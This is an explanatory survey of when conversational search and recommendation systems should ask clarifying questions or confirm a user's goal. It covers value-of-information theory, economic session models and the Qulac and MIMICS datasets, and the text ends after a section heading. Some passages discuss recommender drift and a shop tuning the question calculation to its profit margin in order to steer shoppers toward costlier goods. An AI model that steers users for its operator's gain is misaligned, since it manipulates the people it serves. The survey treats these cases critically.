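# Clarifying questions and confirmation of intent in conversational search and recommendation

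## What it means to clarify, confirm and revise a goal

In conversational search and recommendation, people find things such as web pages, products or films through an exchange of several turns with a program. They usually begin with a short, incomplete request, so the program has to guess what they want. It can improve the guess by asking a clarifying question to find out which of several possible needs the user has. It can also state its guess and let the user approve or correct it, which dialogue researchers call confirmation. Some newer recommenders work from a written profile that the user can edit.

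Search and recommendation developed as separate fields, but the book-length survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2022) treats them together because the same request can fall under either. Its example is "hotels in London", which is a search when it comes from a future tourist comparing areas at a desk, but closer to a request for a recommendation when it comes from someone standing in heavy rain in central London with a smart watch.

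### From a query or a history to a ranked list

Before it receives any queries, a search engine builds an index, a lookup table from words to the documents that contain them. When a query comes in, the engine may rewrite it, for instance to fix spelling or to replace a pronoun with what it refers to. The engine then uses a fast scoring formula to pull a large set of candidates from the index, re-orders them with a slower, more accurate model, and shows the top few.

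*CIR at iKAT SCAI 2026* (Bernard, Keller and Schaer, 2026) describes a conversational system with the same stages and, between them, a decision about whether to ask the user a question. A small language model rewrites the user's latest message as a standalone query, and a larger one picks out relevant statements from a list of facts about the user. A classifier then predicts whether the query needs clarifying. If it does, the system returns only a question. If not, the system fetches 1,000 passages with BM25 (a formula that favours passages where the query's rarer words occur often), re-ranks them with a neural model and writes a single answer of at most 250 tokens, or word fragments. Rewriting the message, choosing which reading of the words to rank highest and deciding to go ahead without asking each involve a guess.

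A recommender can start without a query, using a record of what the person has clicked, bought or rated or, in some systems, a written profile. It estimates a score for each item in the catalogue, drops the items that don't qualify (out of stock, already owned) and shows the highest scorers. It has to infer what the person wants from a history that can be read in several ways. A man who bought a pram last month may be a new father or may have bought a present, and even a new father may just want a novel tonight. Recommendations are also harder for the user to check than search results. A searcher can compare the results with the query she typed, but the behaviour behind a recommendation is, as Zamani and colleagues note, much less visible to the user.

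Researchers sort unclear queries into two kinds, ambiguous and faceted. They follow *Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track*, Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff's report on a search-engine evaluation organised by the US standards agency NIST. An ambiguous query has several meanings, and someone who wants one of them has no use for the others. "The current" could be a radio programme in Minnesota, a newspaper in New Jersey or a magazine in San Antonio. A faceted query has one meaning but several aspects, called facets. Someone who types "volvo" may want a dealer, spare parts or reviews of one model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a person interested in one facet may still be interested in another. That assumption is reasonable, and it also makes a shift between facets look natural, whether the user or the system started it.

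A search engine can handle both kinds of query by hedging, which means mixing results for different needs on one page. For "windows", it might put Microsoft's pages first and include a few about windows for houses. Santos, Macdonald and Ounis built a ranking method on this idea, which favours documents that cover aspects of the query that the ranking has not yet covered. But hedging cannot always cover every need. In the 2009 evaluation, 18.1% of the subtopics (the separate needs behind each query) had no relevant page, and only half of the 50 queries had a relevant page for every subtopic.

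An assistant that names one product, or reads one answer aloud, can hardly cover different meanings of a request. Suppose that seven in ten people who ask for "headphones" want them for running and three in ten want them for travel. A page of ten links can give seven places to running and three to travel, so everyone finds something after a little scanning. An assistant that shows only its best guess gives three in ten people nothing they want. Aliannejadi, Crestani and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, give this as a reason to ask, since a conversational system can return only a few results, often just one, and so needs to be surer of them.

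A wrong guess is also harder to undo in a conversation. On a results page, the user can simply move on to the next link, but in a conversation she has to notice the mistake, explain it and wait for another turn. Until she does, later answers build on the error. Some designs fall in between. Kato and Tanaka, whose work Aliannejadi and colleagues review, found that on small screens, showing results for one facet and offering the other facets as suggested queries is more effective.

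### Questions and confirmations

The working goal is the description of the user's need that the system is currently acting on. Azzopardi, Dubiel and colleagues (2018), in *A Conceptual Framework for Conversational Search and Recommendation*, call it the "current information need". It covers everything the user has asked for so far, not just the latest sentence. If a user asks for a holiday in Italy and then gives 4 May as the date, the working goal is a holiday in Italy from 4 May.

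Suppose the user had said only "on the 4th". Azzopardi and colleagues say the system could leave the month blank, assume May, or ask. Repeated questions will slow the conversation down with details, while repeated assumptions may leave the system with a description of the need quite unlike the user's own. They present the choice as a trade-off between efficiency and accuracy but give no rule for making it.

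Clarifying questions have several uses. In an illustration from Aliannejadi and colleagues, two people with different needs type "dinosaur", get the same opening question, and then see different follow-ups because their answers differ. Zamani and colleagues report a classification based on how people reworded their queries in a commercial search engine. Some questions separate the possible meanings of a query, while others narrow a preference (for whom, where, when, for what purpose), narrow a broad topic, or offer a comparison. Asking a shopper whether her headphones are for running or travel is a question about purpose, as is asking someone who typed "screwdrivers" what the job is.

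A clarifying question leaves the answer open, while a confirmation shows the user the system's current answer. The textbook chapter *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes two forms of confirmation. In explicit confirmation, the system states the working goal, such as a trip from Denver to New York on 21 September, and waits for the caller to say whether it is correct. In implicit confirmation, the system mentions the goal while moving on to the next question. For example, when a caller says he wants to go to Shanghai, the system asks when he wants to travel to Shanghai, and he has to object if it misheard him.

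Explicit confirmation makes mistakes easy to fix, since a plain "no" is enough, but it is slow and awkward. Designers can therefore tie the form to the system's confidence, with three rising thresholds α, β and γ:

| Confidence | What the system does |
|---|---|
| below α | rejects the utterance and says it did not understand |
| from α to β | confirms explicitly |
| from β to γ | confirms implicitly |
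| γ or above | does not confirm |

The scheme relies on the speech recogniser's confidence, so it guards against mishearing. It does not detect when a system recognises the user's words correctly but later departs from them.

### How the idea developed

These systems were modelled on the librarian or other intermediary who draws out what a visitor needs. Zamani and colleagues trace them back to THOMAS, a program that Robert Oddy built in 1977. It showed one reference at a time and let the user accept it, reject it, or pick out terms to pursue, but it kept no model of the user. Nicholas Belkin argued from 1980 that people search because of a gap in their knowledge, and so need several turns to work out what they are asking for. In 1987 Bruce Croft and Roger Thompson added a user model in their system I³R. After the web arrived, research turned to search engine logs, and explicit modelling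 of the dialogue was no longer a focus until the late 2010s. Datasets of clarifying questions followed, beginning in 2019 with Qulac, by Aliannejadi and colleagues.

The paper that supplied much of the revival's vocabulary is by Radlinski and Craswell (2017), *A Theoretical Framework for Conversational Search*. Drawing on studies of human conversation, they proposed five properties that make a search system conversational:

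- User revealment: the system helps the user express her need, or discover it.
- System revealment: the system makes plain what it can do and what it has to offer.
- Mixed initiative: either side can steer the conversation.
- Memory: the user can refer back to earlier statements.
- Set retrieval: the system considers how useful items are together, as well as one by one.

Clarifying questions fall under user revealment and mixed initiative. Confirmation fits best under system revealment as Azzopardi and colleagues interpret it, because they include the system's account of what it has understood.

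In Radlinski and Craswell's definition, the system chooses its actions in response to "a model of current user needs", using both short-term and long-term knowledge of the user, so the working goal is central to their theory. But the two kinds of knowledge can conflict, as when a customer who has often bought luggage says she wants something for running, and the definition does not specify which should take priority. The framework is an argument about design. Radlinski and Craswell reasoned that a system with these properties could be built, but they did not show that it would help people find what they need more often.

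Language models have since removed the need for a stock of ready-made questions, and assistants built on them can now routinely ask their own. Whether they do depends on their training. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, tested two small open models on questions about company finances. Before further training, both answered almost every ambiguous question directly. Afterwards, they correctly chose to ask roughly 70% of the time. But asking helps little if the system then misuses the reply. In the ambiguous cases where the models had rightly asked, only 28% of one model's final answers were correct and 18% of the other's. These are small models tested on one narrow kind of question, so the exact figures won't carry over to the strongest assistants.

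### Revision, drift and a pair of headphones

People's needs change as they search. *Interactive Intent Modeling for Exploratory Search* (2018) describes product comparison as a complex task in which the user has to learn as she goes, and her intent may shift. An intent revision is a change that the user chooses to make to the working goal. For example, a traveller revises her intent when she says that she actually needs to leave on the evening of 3 May.

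Recommender drift is a change in the working goal, or in what the system shows, that the system caused and the user did not choose. For example, someone asks for vegetarian recipes, opens a few high-protein dishes, and is soon shown chicken. Azzopardi and colleagues want an assistant to form "alternative information needs", which are versions of the goal with another country or other dates, so that it can suggest things the user had not considered. An alternative is harmless as a suggestion, but it can become drift if it replaces the working goal without the user adopting it. Azzopardi and colleagues warn that an assistant that does not report its understanding risks straying from what the user wants. They also assume that the assistant serves the user and seeks no benefit of its own, which may not be true of one supplied by a shop that earns more on expensive goods.

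Suppose a shopper asks a store's assistant for headphones. The query is faceted because she could want them for running, which is more likely, or for travel. She says they are for running and should be under $100. Over the next six turns, she asks whether any pair would keep out traffic noise, opens a $130 model that the assistant added to the list, and asks about battery life. By then the assistant is ranking noise-cancelling models at $240. At several points, the assistant could have asked about her goal, restated it, or continued without checking.

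| Moment | A question it could ask | A goal it could restate | What silence leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks for headphones | Are they for running or for travel? | Headphones for running, as the likelier guess | Which use she has in mind |
| She asks about traffic noise | Does she want active noise cancelling, or just a snug fit? | Running headphones under $100 that block some noise | Whether noise now matters more to her than price |
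| A $130 model enters the list | Would she go above $100? | Running headphones, now up to $130 | Whether the price limit still holds |
| $240 models top the ranking | Is she now shopping for travel? | Noise-cancelling headphones for travel, around $240 | Whether the purpose and the budget are still hers |

Restating the goal right after she says "running, under $100" would add little. A restatement starts to be useful at the third row, where the list conflicts with something she said. An implicit confirmation there could simply be a remark that the noise-cancelling pairs start at $130. If she doesn't respond to that, she may have agreed, or she may not have noticed.

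Now suppose she clicks on the first $240 model. She may have remembered a long flight next month and decided that one good pair is worth the money, or she may still want cheap headphones for running and be looking at the best of what is on the screen. The log shows the same click either way. How much an observer can learn from it depends on how much more likely the click is in one case than in the other. Say she would click with probability 0.6 if she had changed her mind and 0.4 if she had not. An observer who started at even odds should then put the chance of a real change at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), or only 60%. The click is even harder to interpret because the screen no longer shows any running pairs under $100 that she could have preferred.

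A purchase would be stronger evidence that she wants the $240 pair, because she would have to pay for it. But it would not show whether she changed her mind before the list changed or because of it. A remark that she was willing to spend more, made before the more expensive models appeared, would be much stronger evidence that she had revised her goal, because she would be likely to make it if she had and very unlikely to if she had not.

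## Theory: when a question is worth its cost

A shopping assistant that asks a customer what she wants headphones for could recommend a better pair, but she has to stop and answer. Decision theorists compare such benefits and burdens using the value of information, an idea that Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in 1961 and Ronald Howard developed in 1966.

### The value-of-information rule

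Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state the rule for assistants built on language models. Let θ stand for what the user wants, such as headphones for running, and let b(θ) be the probability that the system gives to each possibility. Let a be a result the system could show, and U(θ, a) how good that result is for someone who wants θ. If the system acts now, the best it can expect is

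V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

where the sum runs over everything the user might want. Suppose the system first asks a question q. The user gives an answer y, the system updates its probabilities to b_y, and it chooses again. It doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability p(y | q):

V_after(q) = Σ p(y | q) V(b_y)

The value of a question q is V_after(q) − V(b), where V_after(q) is the expected value of the best result after hearing the answer and V(b) is the value of the best result now. The system should ask if this difference is greater than c, the cost of asking. If there are several possible questions, it asks the one whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and it repeats the calculation after each answer until no question's value exceeds its cost.

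This calculation covers only the next question, so it can be wrong when the value of one answer depends on another. An answer about purpose might change nothing until the system also has the user's budget, and a system using the one-step calculation would then ask neither question.

In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) applied the idea to ranking clarifying questions. They collected about 77,000 posts from three technical help forums, each with a question that a reader had asked and the poster's reply. For a new post, their model took ten candidate questions from similar posts and scored each one by the usefulness of its possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer was. That score corresponds to V_after. Ranking doesn't require subtracting the value of acting now, which is the same for every candidate, but a system needs both that value and the cost of asking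 to decide whether to ask at all.

Rao and Daumé's evidence that the theory improves the ranking is modest. In 500 posts judged by pairs of experts, 27.7% of the model's first choices were questions that at least one expert had called the best, compared with 25.2% for a neural network with the same information and 17.5% for random choice. When they removed the question that the reader had originally asked, the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant. They also measured usefulness by how complete the post became, which is not quite the same as whether the poster got help.

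### The headphone question in numbers

Suppose, as before, that seven in ten people who ask for headphones want them for running and three in ten for travel, and that the assistant will recommend one kind. The right kind is worth 1 to the shopper, and the wrong kind is worth 0.2 because she can still make some use of it. Guessing "running" is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the assistant asks and always gets a correct answer, the result is worth 1.00, so the question adds 0.24. This is the chance that the guess is wrong (0.3) times the value lost when it is wrong (0.8).

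Answers can also be wrong because people misread questions or tap the wrong button, and later experiments measured how often this happens. Suppose 15% of answers are wrong, whichever kind the shopper wants. The assistant then recommends the right kind 85% of the time, so the result is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.88, and the gain halves to 0.12.

Some shoppers will leave when they see a question. If a share d of all shoppers leave with nothing for this reason, and asking has no other drawback, asking is worthwhile as long as 0.88 × (1 − d) is more than 0.76. This is true when d is below 0.12 / 0.88, or about 13.6%.

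| Wrong answers | Value after asking | Gain over guessing | Share of users whose leaving cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.24 | 24% |
| 15% | 0.88 | 0.12 | 13.6% |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0 | 0% |

If users answer wrongly 30% of the time, the question is worthless, because an answer of "travel" is as likely to come from a runner who made a mistake (0.7 × 0.3) as from a traveller who answered correctly (0.3 × 0.7).

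The break-even share counts only people who would have stayed if the assistant had shown them something without asking a question. It also leaves out the time that those who stay spend answering, so the true limit is lower.

These sums show why a fixed confidence threshold is a poor guide to when to ask. An assistant that is 70% sure should ask if a wrong guess loses 0.8. If a wrong guess loses only 0.05, a perfect answer to its question adds 0.015 on average, and the assistant may as well guess. Dong and colleagues made the same point with a guessing game in which naming an animal correctly was worth 1 and diagnosing a disease correctly was worth 10.

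A question can also be informative without being useful. Suppose half of the shoppers want black headphones and half want white, and every model comes in both colours. By the usual measure, asking about colour yields one bit of information, while asking about running or travel yields about 0.88 bits. A system that picked the most informative question would therefore ask about colour, although the answer would not change which model it recommends. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking the traveller which airline she prefers would reveal something about her, but the system would need to know when she must arrive to choose between the flights.

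The calculation depends on accurate probabilities. Dong and colleagues had language models estimate them, and compared the rule with simpler policies whose settings they tuned for each cost. In one set of tests on the guessing game, the rule beat the best tuned policy when a question cost 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05. At 0.10, the rule scored 1.38 and the best tuned policy scored 2.28. At 0.20, the rule scored −0.96, below the 0 that never asking would have scored. With accurate probabilities, the rule could not do worse on average than never asking, because it allows a question only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

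### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Sometimes a system can also do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) analyzed this case for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could open her calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

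Each option has one value if the user has the goal and another if she does not, and its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by the probability p that she has it. The same calculation applies to the shopper who clicked on a $240 pair after asking for running headphones under $100. The goal in question is now an expensive pair for travel. With made-up values, the options might look like this:

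| What the assistant does | She has changed her goal | She has not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to travel headphones around $240 | 1 | 0 | p |
| Asks whether she is now shopping for travel | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.2p |
| Keeps to running headphones under $100 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 − 0.7p |

Setting the values of neighbouring options equal gives two thresholds for p, the probability that the user's goal has really changed. The assistant should keep the old goal if p is below 0.33, ask if it is between 0.33 and 0.875, and switch if it is above 0.875. After the click, p is 0.60, and asking is worth 0.82, compared with 0.60 for switching and 0.58 for keeping the old goal.

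The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the shopper is in a hurry and an unneeded question is worth 0.4 to her instead of 0.7, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.8. If it is worth only 0.1, asking is never the best choice. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, which raises the probability needed to justify acting. LookOut also let users set the thresholds. If the user didn't answer its question, it waited a while, displayed an apology and disappeared.

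The dialogue systems described earlier also use thresholds to choose between explicit and implicit confirmation. Horvitz adds an account of how to derive thresholds from the consequences of each kind of mistake. However, he reduces the exchange between system and user to two numbers, 0.9 and 0.7, which already include the effort of answering and the chance of a wrong answer. Someone has to estimate that effort and that chance before the thresholds are meaningful.

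### Questions before or after the results

*Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search* (Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas, 2022) models whole search sessions, which can include several queries, several questions and many results, to work out how a user could find a given amount of useful material with the least effort. It compares two patterns that researchers had observed in real conversations. In "feedback first", the system asks its clarifying questions and then shows results. In "feedback after", it shows results, asks a follow-up question, and shows more.

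Q is the number of queries, F the number of rounds of feedback per query, and A the number of results the user examines in each batch. Cq, Cf and Ca are the costs of one query, one round of feedback and one examined result. The exponents α, β and γ express how productive querying, examining and feedback are, though γ works differently in the two models.

| | Feedback first | Feedback after |
|---|---|---|
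| Cost to the user | Q·Cq + Q·F·Cf + Q·A·Ca | Q·Cq + Q·F·Cf + Q·(1 + F)·A·Ca |
| Useful material found | Q^(α + γF) · A^β | Q^α · (1 + F)^γ · A^β |
| If answering becomes cheaper | More rounds of feedback | More rounds of feedback |
| If a new query becomes costlier | More rounds of feedback | More rounds of feedback |
| If each round becomes more effective | Fewer rounds needed | More rounds worthwhile |

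The cost functions differ only in the last term. When feedback comes after results, the user has another batch to examine after every round, so that term includes the factor 1 + F.

The models differ on whether better questions justify asking more of them. If one good question before the search makes the query sharp enough, a second only adds effort. If the questions barely improve the query, none is worth asking. Asking before the search therefore makes most sense when the questions are of at least middling quality, and fewer should be asked when they are very good. When feedback comes after results, a more effective round makes the next batch of results more useful, so the user has reason to continue.

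For feedback after results, Azzopardi and colleagues solve for the best number of rounds:

F = [(γ − β)·Cq + (β − α)·Cf] / [(α − γ)·Cf]

If α = 0.8, β = 0.4, γ = 0.6 and writing a new query costs four times as much as answering a question, the formula gives two rounds. Halving the cost of an answer raises this to six, and raising γ to 0.65 instead gives four. Small errors in the inputs can therefore change the recommended number of rounds a great deal, and Azzopardi and colleagues had no estimates of the inputs. They offer the models as a source of hypotheses about average sessions.

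The formula for feedback first also has an odd consequence. Feedback enters only through the exponent on Q. When a user makes a single query, Q is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the model implies that a clarifying question can never help a shopper who makes one request. The headphone example contradicts this. The model fits sessions with several queries better.

*Exploring the economics of conversational search sessions* (Ghosh, Gogoi and Chua, 2023) applied a cost-benefit model to real sessions. It classified user and system actions by type, then used these types, the number of turns and the time taken to predict how users rated their satisfaction and success. The average error was 0.5 on a five-point scale. That is hard to interpret without knowing how much the ratings varied, because if most people gave a 4 or a 5, always predicting 4.5 would do about as well. Predicting satisfaction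 also doesn't provide the costs that the economic models need.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to show results first: the user can correct a bad guess. In the headphone example, suppose every answer or correction leads to the right pair. Asking first requires an answer from every shopper, while guessing first requires a correction from three in ten. Asking is better only if a correction takes more than 3.3 times as much effort as an answer. That is more likely in a conversation than on a results page, where a wrong guess is easier to undo.

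Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this comparison into an assistant and tested it with simulated users. When the users could make corrections, the assistant asked fewer questions and its total number of questions and corrections fell, while the totals for the other methods rose. The argument depends on the user noticing the error, and a shopper who assumes that the store has nothing cheaper will not correct anything.

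### Whether people ask as the rule predicts

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people weigh uncertainty against cost. In their first experiment, 125 people read short scenes, such as a customer in a bar asking what drinks there are. They chose between listing everything, listing only one kind of drink, and asking what the customer wanted. The bar had either two or four drinks of each kind. The customer was either equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, or almost certain to want one in particular.

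People asked more often if they were unsure what the customer wanted when the list was long, but uncertainty made no clear difference when it was short. The rule predicts this, because a bartender with only four drinks can name them all.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the choices by expected regret, which is how much a person loses, on average, by taking the best available action now instead of acting with full knowledge. It equals the value of a perfectly answered question, which is 0.24 in the headphone example. With the average values they fitted to the data, expected regret for a long list is 0.32 when the customer's wish is unclear and 0.17 when it is fairly clear. For a short list, it is 0.11 in both cases. The model matched how often people asked, but not all of their other choices, partly because people tended to pick whichever kind of drink was mentioned last in the scene.

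In the second experiment, 120 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to carry out an instruction or to ask about it first. One example was fetching a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. A little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points compared with none, but a lot of uncertainty raised it no further. Higher stakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4.5 points. These results fit the rule if a question was already clearly worth asking in the easy cases, but they could equally mean that people ask whenever they notice any doubt and pay little attention to the stakes.

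Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary the cost of asking in either experiment, so half of the rule remains untested. Their participants also imagined asking questions, while the user of a search assistant has to answer them. A person may judge sensibly when to ask a customer something and still lose patience with a machine that asks her the same thing.

### Training systems to ask by the rule

Several groups in 2026 turned the rule into a training target for language models. Huang and colleagues run the rest of a conversation several times from the same point, with and without a question, and use the difference in average results as the training signal. This measures the question's value to the system as it is, which can be negative. The textbook calculation assumes a system that makes the best use of every answer. Hearing an answer can't lower such a system's expected results, since the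 system can always ignore it. Huang and colleagues' measure is better for models like Su and Healey's, which usually gave a wrong final answer even after asking a suitable question.

Other researchers reward information itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards questions whose answers raise the probability the model assigns to the right outcome. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines a similar reward with a bonus for asking when the request is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues compared information with measured value as ways to choose which questions their system should try out during training. Value did better in all six settings. In two of them, airline and telecoms service, using information was worse than no guidance, perhaps because informative questions used up turns that the system needed for the task.

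Papers differ on whether the measure of a question's value should change as the system learns. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* scores answers with a separate, fixed model so that the reward can't drift during training. Huang and colleagues keep re-measuring, arguing that a system needs fewer questions as it gets better at guessing and gains more from each question as it gets better at using the answers. When they stopped updating the part of their system that predicts a question's value, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

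In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask clarifying questions for image generation. They removed some of the details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for the share it recovered by questioning a simulated user. They then asked 76 people to recreate photographs by describing them and answering as many questions as they liked. Images made with the trained model were closer to the photographs than those made with the untrained one, and people answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90. This is the best evidence here that training on the value of answers helps real users, although every participant had a fixed target to look at throughout.

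### Costs and goals that the theory leaves unmeasured

To apply the rule, c must be in the same units as the value of the result, and none of these researchers measured c for real users. In the headphone example, someone would have to decide whether ten seconds of a shopper's time is worth 0.01 or 0.1 of a good recommendation. It is also unclear what to measure. People in Pranav and colleagues' study answered fewer questions with the trained model and finished sooner (440 seconds against 534), but the questions and answers were longer, and the average conversation grew from about 195 words to 267. Whether c fell depends on whether people mind the interruptions more than the reading and typing.

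Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, divide the cost of a question into the notification, the time the person spends answering, and the delay to the task while the question waits. They study several agents that share one person's attention, and show that an agent cannot decide when to ask from its own uncertainty alone, because its question may delay a more urgent one. They too assume the values of these costs.

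Annoyance may also build up over a session, but Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question, which they call a simplification. Suppose each of five questions is worth 0.05. At a flat cost of 0.03, all five are worth asking. If the cost instead starts at 0.03 and rises by 0.01 with each question, the third only breaks even and the assistant should stop after two. Pranav and colleagues gave some of their simulated users limited patience, but chose the pattern by judgement.

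Some questions have value that the rule does not count. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that asking may be polite or help the relationship even when the answer has no value as information, meaning that it does not change the system's beliefs, its authorization, or the value of its later actions. Authorization matters for confirmation because an assistant that is 95% sure the shopper has raised her budget would learn little by checking, but her "yes" would give it permission to act on the new figure.

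A harder problem is that many shoppers do not yet know what they want, while the mathematics treats θ as an existing preference for the system to discover. Someone who has never thought about noise cancelling may decide she wants it because the assistant asked. If a designer then measures the question's value by how well the final recommendation suits her new preference, the question will look like a success even if it steered her away from cheaper headphones that would have suited her just as well. Huang et al. and Pranav et al. leave changing goals to future work. The rule also maximises whatever U measures, so a shop that defined U as its profit margin could use the same calculation to find the questions most likely to raise the bill.

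## Datasets of clarifying questions

To measure how much a clarifying question improves search results, a researcher has to know what the user wanted, how she would have answered, and which pages would have satisfied her. Search logs don't contain this information. Starting in 2019, researchers built datasets that supply some or all of it, so they could compare ways of asking questions without recruiting people for every test.

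### Qulac and its stored answers

Qulac (short for "questions for lack of clarity") uses 198 queries from the TREC Web Track of 2009 to 2012, the source of the distinction between ambiguous and faceted queries. In Qulac, 57 queries are ambiguous and 141 are faceted. The TREC organisers had already listed the separate needs behind each query, and their assessors had judged which pages met each need. Aliannejadi and Crestani used these lists to split the queries into 762 needs, about four per query, and treated each need as that of a different user who types the same query. They call every need a facet, even when the query is ambiguous.

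For each query, two crowd workers looked through three pages of search results and wrote six questions each, as if they were a conversational assistant. Two experts removed duplicates and invalid questions, then wrote new ones for any facet that the workers had missed. This left 2,639 questions, or about 13 per topic. Other workers wrote the answers. Each worker saw a query, a description of one facet and one question, and answered as someone who wanted information about that facet. This produced 10,277 question-and-answer pairs, covering every combination of topic, facet and question.

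With these pairs, a program can simulate the user. For example, it might pick the query "euclid" and the facet "information about the Greek mathematician". The system under test sees only the query and chooses a question from the stock, such as "Do you want a biography?" The program looks up the stored answer for that facet, "Yes". The system searches again using the query, the question and the answer, and the program scores the new ranking against the TREC judgements for that facet. Another research group can run the same test on a different system and compare the scores directly.

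The method has two main limits. A system can ask only the questions in the dataset, because no others have written answers. And every imaginary user replies, however tedious the question, so researchers can use Qulac to measure how much a question helps but not how much it burdens the user.

### What one good question could gain

Precision at rank one (P@1) is the share of searches in which the top result is relevant, so it suits an assistant that gives only one result. When Aliannejadi and Crestani searched with the query alone, P@1 was 0.193. It rose to 0.499 after one question chosen by an "oracle".

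That is a relative gain of 158%. The paper's abstract reports a P@1 gain of over 170%, but in the detailed results that figure is the 173% gain in nDCG@1, a related measure that gives more credit to highly relevant pages.

The oracle tries every question for the topic with its stored answer and keeps the one that produces the best ranking. The gain is therefore an upper bound for this set of questions and this search method. A real system could not reach it even if it could predict exactly how each kind of user would answer. If four people with different needs type the same query, the oracle can ask each a different first question, but a real system has to ask them all the same one because it can't tell them apart until they have answered something.

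Aliannejadi and Crestani also ran a larger test that included artificial conversations with several questions. P@1 was 0.184 with the query alone, 0.266 with questions chosen by their trained model, and 0.382 with questions chosen by the oracle. The model closed about two-fifths of the gap between the query alone and the oracle. A simple formula that needed no training on the questions reached 0.255, so the model's training added little. Asking the worst available question lowered P@1 to 0.145.

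The trained model improved the results for 45% of facets and made them worse for 19%. Some of the losses came from poor use of the answer. One user wanted to know how to do the sit-and-reach test, which measures flexibility. The system asked whether she wanted to know how to perform the test, and she answered, "Yes, I do." The question matched what she wanted, but the results got much worse because the search method worked by matching words and her answer contained no useful ones. The reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant page, fell by 0.75, as it would if that page dropped from first place to fourth.

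The oracle's questions helped more with ambiguous queries than with faceted ones, as their definitions would suggest. The average reciprocal rank rose by 0.39 for ambiguous queries and 0.29 for faceted ones.

### ClariQ, MIMICS and MIMICS-Duo

Every query in Qulac is ambiguous or faceted, so researchers can use it to study which question to ask but not whether to ask one. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) describes ClariQ, which also builds on the TREC queries and contains conversations of one or more turns. Each request has a score from 1 (no clarification needed) to 4 (impossible to answer properly without clarification). A system can learn from these scores to predict whether a new request needs a question, a task called clarification-need prediction. But the scores reflect only the request, not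 how much a wrong answer would matter or how much a question would burden the user.

The questions in Qulac came from crowd workers, and the users were imaginary. Zamani, Quispe and colleagues (2020), in *MIMICS*, instead released real queries from Microsoft's search engine Bing, with questions that Bing's software had generated. Bing showed each question in a pane above the results, with two to five answers that the user could click. The collection has three parts:

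- MIMICS-Click pairs each of 414,362 queries with one pane and a measure of how often people clicked on it.
- MIMICS-ClickExplore has several panes for each of 64,007 queries. Bing showed them to different groups of users, so researchers can compare panes for the same query.
- MIMICS-Manual has quality labels instead of clicks. At least three trained annotators rated each question, its set of answers, and the page of results behind each answer as good, fair or bad.

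The engagement level measures clicks on a scale from 0 to 10. Panes that nobody clicked get 0, and the rest fall into ten equal-sized groups ordered by click rate. A pane at level 8 therefore has a higher click rate than one at level 4, but not necessarily twice as high.

MIMICS is much larger than Qulac, but its questions vary little in wording. About 95% of the panes in MIMICS-Click have the same text, "select one to refine your search", so the panes differ mostly in the answers they offer. For privacy, Zamani and colleagues kept only queries that at least 40 people had submitted in the past year. This excludes unusual queries, for which a search engine has less past user behaviour from which to infer intent.

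Only 106 query-pane pairs appear in both MIMICS-Manual and MIMICS-ClickExplore, too few to test whether annotators like the same panes that users click. For *MIMICS-Duo*, Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues (2022) therefore paid crowd workers to judge the panes for 306 queries from MIMICS-ClickExplore, each with at least three panes. Some workers compared all the panes for a query. Others rated the quality of a single pane, or said how well its answers covered the query, how varied they were, whether they made sense and whether they were in the right order.

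| Dataset | Size | Source | What is labelled | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qulac | 198 topics, 762 facets, 10,277 question-and-answer pairs | TREC queries, crowd workers | Answers, and relevant pages for each facet | Which question most improves the results |
| ClariQ | Conversations of one or more turns | TREC queries, crowd workers | As in Qulac, plus need for clarification from 1 to 4 | Whether to ask, and which question |
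| MIMICS-Click | 414,362 queries, one pane each | Bing | Clicks | Which panes attract clicks |
| MIMICS-ClickExplore | 64,007 queries, 168,921 panes | Bing | Clicks | Which of several panes for one query attracts most clicks |
| MIMICS-Manual | 2,464 queries, 2,832 panes | Bing, trained annotators | Quality | Which panes annotators prefer |
| MIMICS-Duo | 306 queries, 1,034 panes | Bing, crowd workers | Clicks and quality | Whether quality labels predict clicks |

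None of the Bing datasets records what an individual user wanted, so a researcher cannot use them to check whether a pane led anyone to the right page.

### Whether people click on the questions that annotators like

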